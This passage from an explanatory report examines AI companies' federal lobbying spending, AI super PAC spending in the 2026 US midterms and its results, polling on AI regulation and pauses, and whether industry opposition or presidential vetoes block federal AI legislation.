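OpenAI is harder to classify. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. The next month, Time magazine reported that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. In 2024 it opposed the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, saying that such rules belonged at the federal level. That position is consistent with Altman's testimony, but Brockman's donations are harder to reconcile with the memo he and Altman published in November, which proposed that labs prove their safeguards before crossing capability thresholds. Brockman may have changed his mind since donating. Stan reports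 that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Other companies have also sent mixed messages. According to Representative Foster, Nvidia was more positive about chip tracking in private than its trade association was in public. Elon Musk endorsed pacing in September, a few months after he reportedly warned against letting the government block models.

### What they spend on lobbying

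Companies have to report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. The first-half figures below come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a Financial Times review of these filings. Meta's total comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and the combined figure comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the government watchdog group POGO.

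| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September | About $7.5 million |

Anthropic nearly tripled its spending in the first half of the year and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as before. By POGO's count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, including about $18 million in nine months this year. By comparison, CAISI could get at most $10 million for all of fiscal 2026.

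These totals don't show what the companies asked for. Each report lists the subjects of the lobbying but gives one sum for all of them, so Google's figure includes advertising and antitrust, and Anthropic's includes lobbying for stricter rules. Most of the companies in the table have never endorsed a binding federal safety bill, but Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", since Anthropic outspent OpenAI.

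### Where the campaign money went

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited by Stan. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants tighter limits on political money, counted more than $180 million in gifts from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors before the midterms. That total is larger partly because it counts what groups received, including nonprofits that don't have to disclose their donors, rather than only what super PACs spent on races.

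Almost a third of the $79 million went to a single Democratic primary. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan, and Leading the Future targeted him as a warning to other politicians. One of its ads attacked his former job at Palantir and that company's work for immigration authorities, not his AI law. The table shows this race and some of the main November contests, with figures from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

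| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
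| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost to Troy Jackson (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost to Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
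| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost to Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, paid for an ad in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules.

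*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October. The groups grew much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge's analysis in The Intercept found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future's network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

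### What the midterms showed

Shakeel Hashim (2026) argued in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the morning after the election, that members of Congress would now be less afraid of the industry's money. He wrote that Leading the Future had lost the only competitive race it entered, while groups favoring safety rules "won big". But he thought AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026) gave AI a larger role in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writing that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects hearings and subpoenas in the new Congress.

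The results don't show how much the spending mattered, because Democrats won almost everywhere. Most Republicans supported by AI groups on either side lost, including Marques, whom Public First had backed. An opponent of regulation could argue that Graham, like Evans in Colorado, lost because she was a Republican in a terrible year for Republicans. A better test would be whether Graham did worse than other South Carolina Republicans on the same ballot.

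Win rates are even less useful. Groups can raise theirs by giving to candidates who are sure to win, as Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future is modeled, has done. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent this year. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's early record has the same problem. In March, its Republican arm spent nearly $1.3 million on two Texas candidates, Gober and Steinmann, who each won their primary without a runoff, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

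It is hard to tell how much Leading the Future's spending contributed to Bores's defeat in the New York primary, which looks like the industry's clearest victory. Lasher was already the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him, Fortune (2026) reported. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Candidates elsewhere may still have learned that writing an AI law can bring $8 million in attacks, and fear of such attacks could influence Congress even if they change no election results.

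Ballot measures are better evidence about the issue, because voters answered a question about AI infrastructure without having to choose a candidate. They voted against data centers in 40 of 41 measures, according to Stan. But a person can oppose a data center because it is noisy and might raise local electricity bills, and have no opinion about testing frontier models. Representative Trahan reads the election more broadly. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), she argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

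### What the polls say

Polls generally show majority support for caution about AI development. In September 2026, a Verasight poll found 63 percent for slowing it down and 5 percent for speeding it up. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in an AP-NORC poll the same month, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow". The figure was lower, at half of voters, in a poll reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026).

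The parties differ less on AI than on most subjects. On September 15 and 16, an online poll titled *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety was the choice of 76 percent and innovation of 12 percent, with a margin of error of four points. Among Republicans, 73 percent chose safety and 18 percent chose innovation. Of all voters polled, 19 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, though 29 percent weren't sure.

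Some of these poll questions are so easy to agree with that the answers are weak evidence of support for the bills. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 percent thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. Someone who wants only incident reports and someone who wants to ban superintelligence could both say yes. Questions about "safety" or "innovation" also leave out the trade-offs involved in either.

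Pollsters have asked about a pause or ban less often. In spring 2023, YouGov asked questions that mentioned technology leaders' calls for a pause and found 58 to 61 percent support, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities used more neutral wording and found 51 percent in favor and 25 percent against. In the fall of 2025, 64 percent of 2,000 adults told the Future of Life Institute that developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its wording deserves some suspicion. But *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a similar result from an October 2026 study by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. None of these polls asked about 20-year prison terms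 or a halt to models already on sale, both of which the Sanders and Casar bill could bring.

Voters seem less worried about China than senators are. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. About half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. But respondents could call every goal important, so these answers don't show what they would give up. Gallup asked more directly about a trade-off in spring 2025, when it surveyed more than 3,000 adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group focused on technological competition with China. Eighty percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred speed. Yet 79 percent also thought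 it at least somewhat important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Support for a pause would probably be lower than the Verasight figure suggests if pollsters told people that a pause might put China ahead.

In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, mostly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life. This opposition makes it easier to win support for a freeze on data center construction than for a limit on training runs, though a freeze would do less to slow frontier development.

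Even large majorities may not influence Congress much if AI ranks low among voters' concerns. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune in June that he wasn't convinced AI was a top priority for voters. Hashim favors strong AI legislation but reached a similar conclusion about the November elections. A senator who ignores a 76 percent majority risks little if few of those people choose candidates based on AI, while companies whose profits depend on a bill will take the senator's vote into account.

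### Whether industry is the main obstacle

Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, thinks Congress's habit of giving in to technology companies is a major threat to AI regulation. She argues in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* (2026) that both parties have yielded to the industry's money and access, and to its warnings about the economy and national security. Representative Thomas Massie, who is leaving Congress, wrote that it won't "ever bite the hand that feeds it", according to Newsweek.

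The best evidence for this view comes from cases where an order or bill changed after companies objected. The testing period in Trump's executive order shrank from 90 days to 30, and Nvidia got a chip measure removed from last year's defense bill. But companies have also lost, and lobbying seems to work best when few people are paying attention. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws that many companies wanted, and this year congressional leaders put three chip measures in the defense bill over Nvidia's opposition.

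Congress did nothing in September, even after Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed a slowdown, which suggests that industry opposition isn't the main obstacle. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had never seen an industry ask for regulation like this, according to Stanciuc. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished work such as the budget and asked, "So you think we’re going to get AI done?" Mark Warner said Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". The evidence isn't conclusive, because the executives endorsed an idea and not a bill, and investors like Andreessen hadn't joined them. The crowded calendar is also partly a choice, since leaders find time for what they consider urgent.

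Party strategy probably contributed. Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, so those who expected to gain seats in November had reason to wait for a stronger bill in January. Republicans had little to gain by forcing Trump to sign or veto a bill before an election. Rouhandeh writes that Trump has tied his economic program and congressional Republicans to the AI industry. The senators who negotiated over the summer also disagreed on substance, such as who should run the tests, which people disagree about even without lobbying.

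The president's position is the largest current obstacle to these proposals. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto any federal AI law, so a bill could fail even with the support of every leading AI company. His opposition is partly connected to the industry's. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that his order against state laws pointedly supported industry lobbyists, and the Campaign Legal Center describes large gifts from AI companies to his inauguration. But Trump also has his own reasons, including competition with China, and nobody outside the White House can say what he would do without the donations.

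Industry opposition is more likely to determine how strong a law is than whether Congress passes one. Companies that accept federal rules can still ask for broad preemption, or for a regulator that can't block a release, as OpenAI did in June. Hashim expects companies to soften their opposition now that Democrats are taking over, and he predicts that a bill stronger than the July version of the FRONTIER Act will pass in early 2027. If companies do soften and Trump still vetoes the bill, it will be much harder to blame the veto on industry lobbying.
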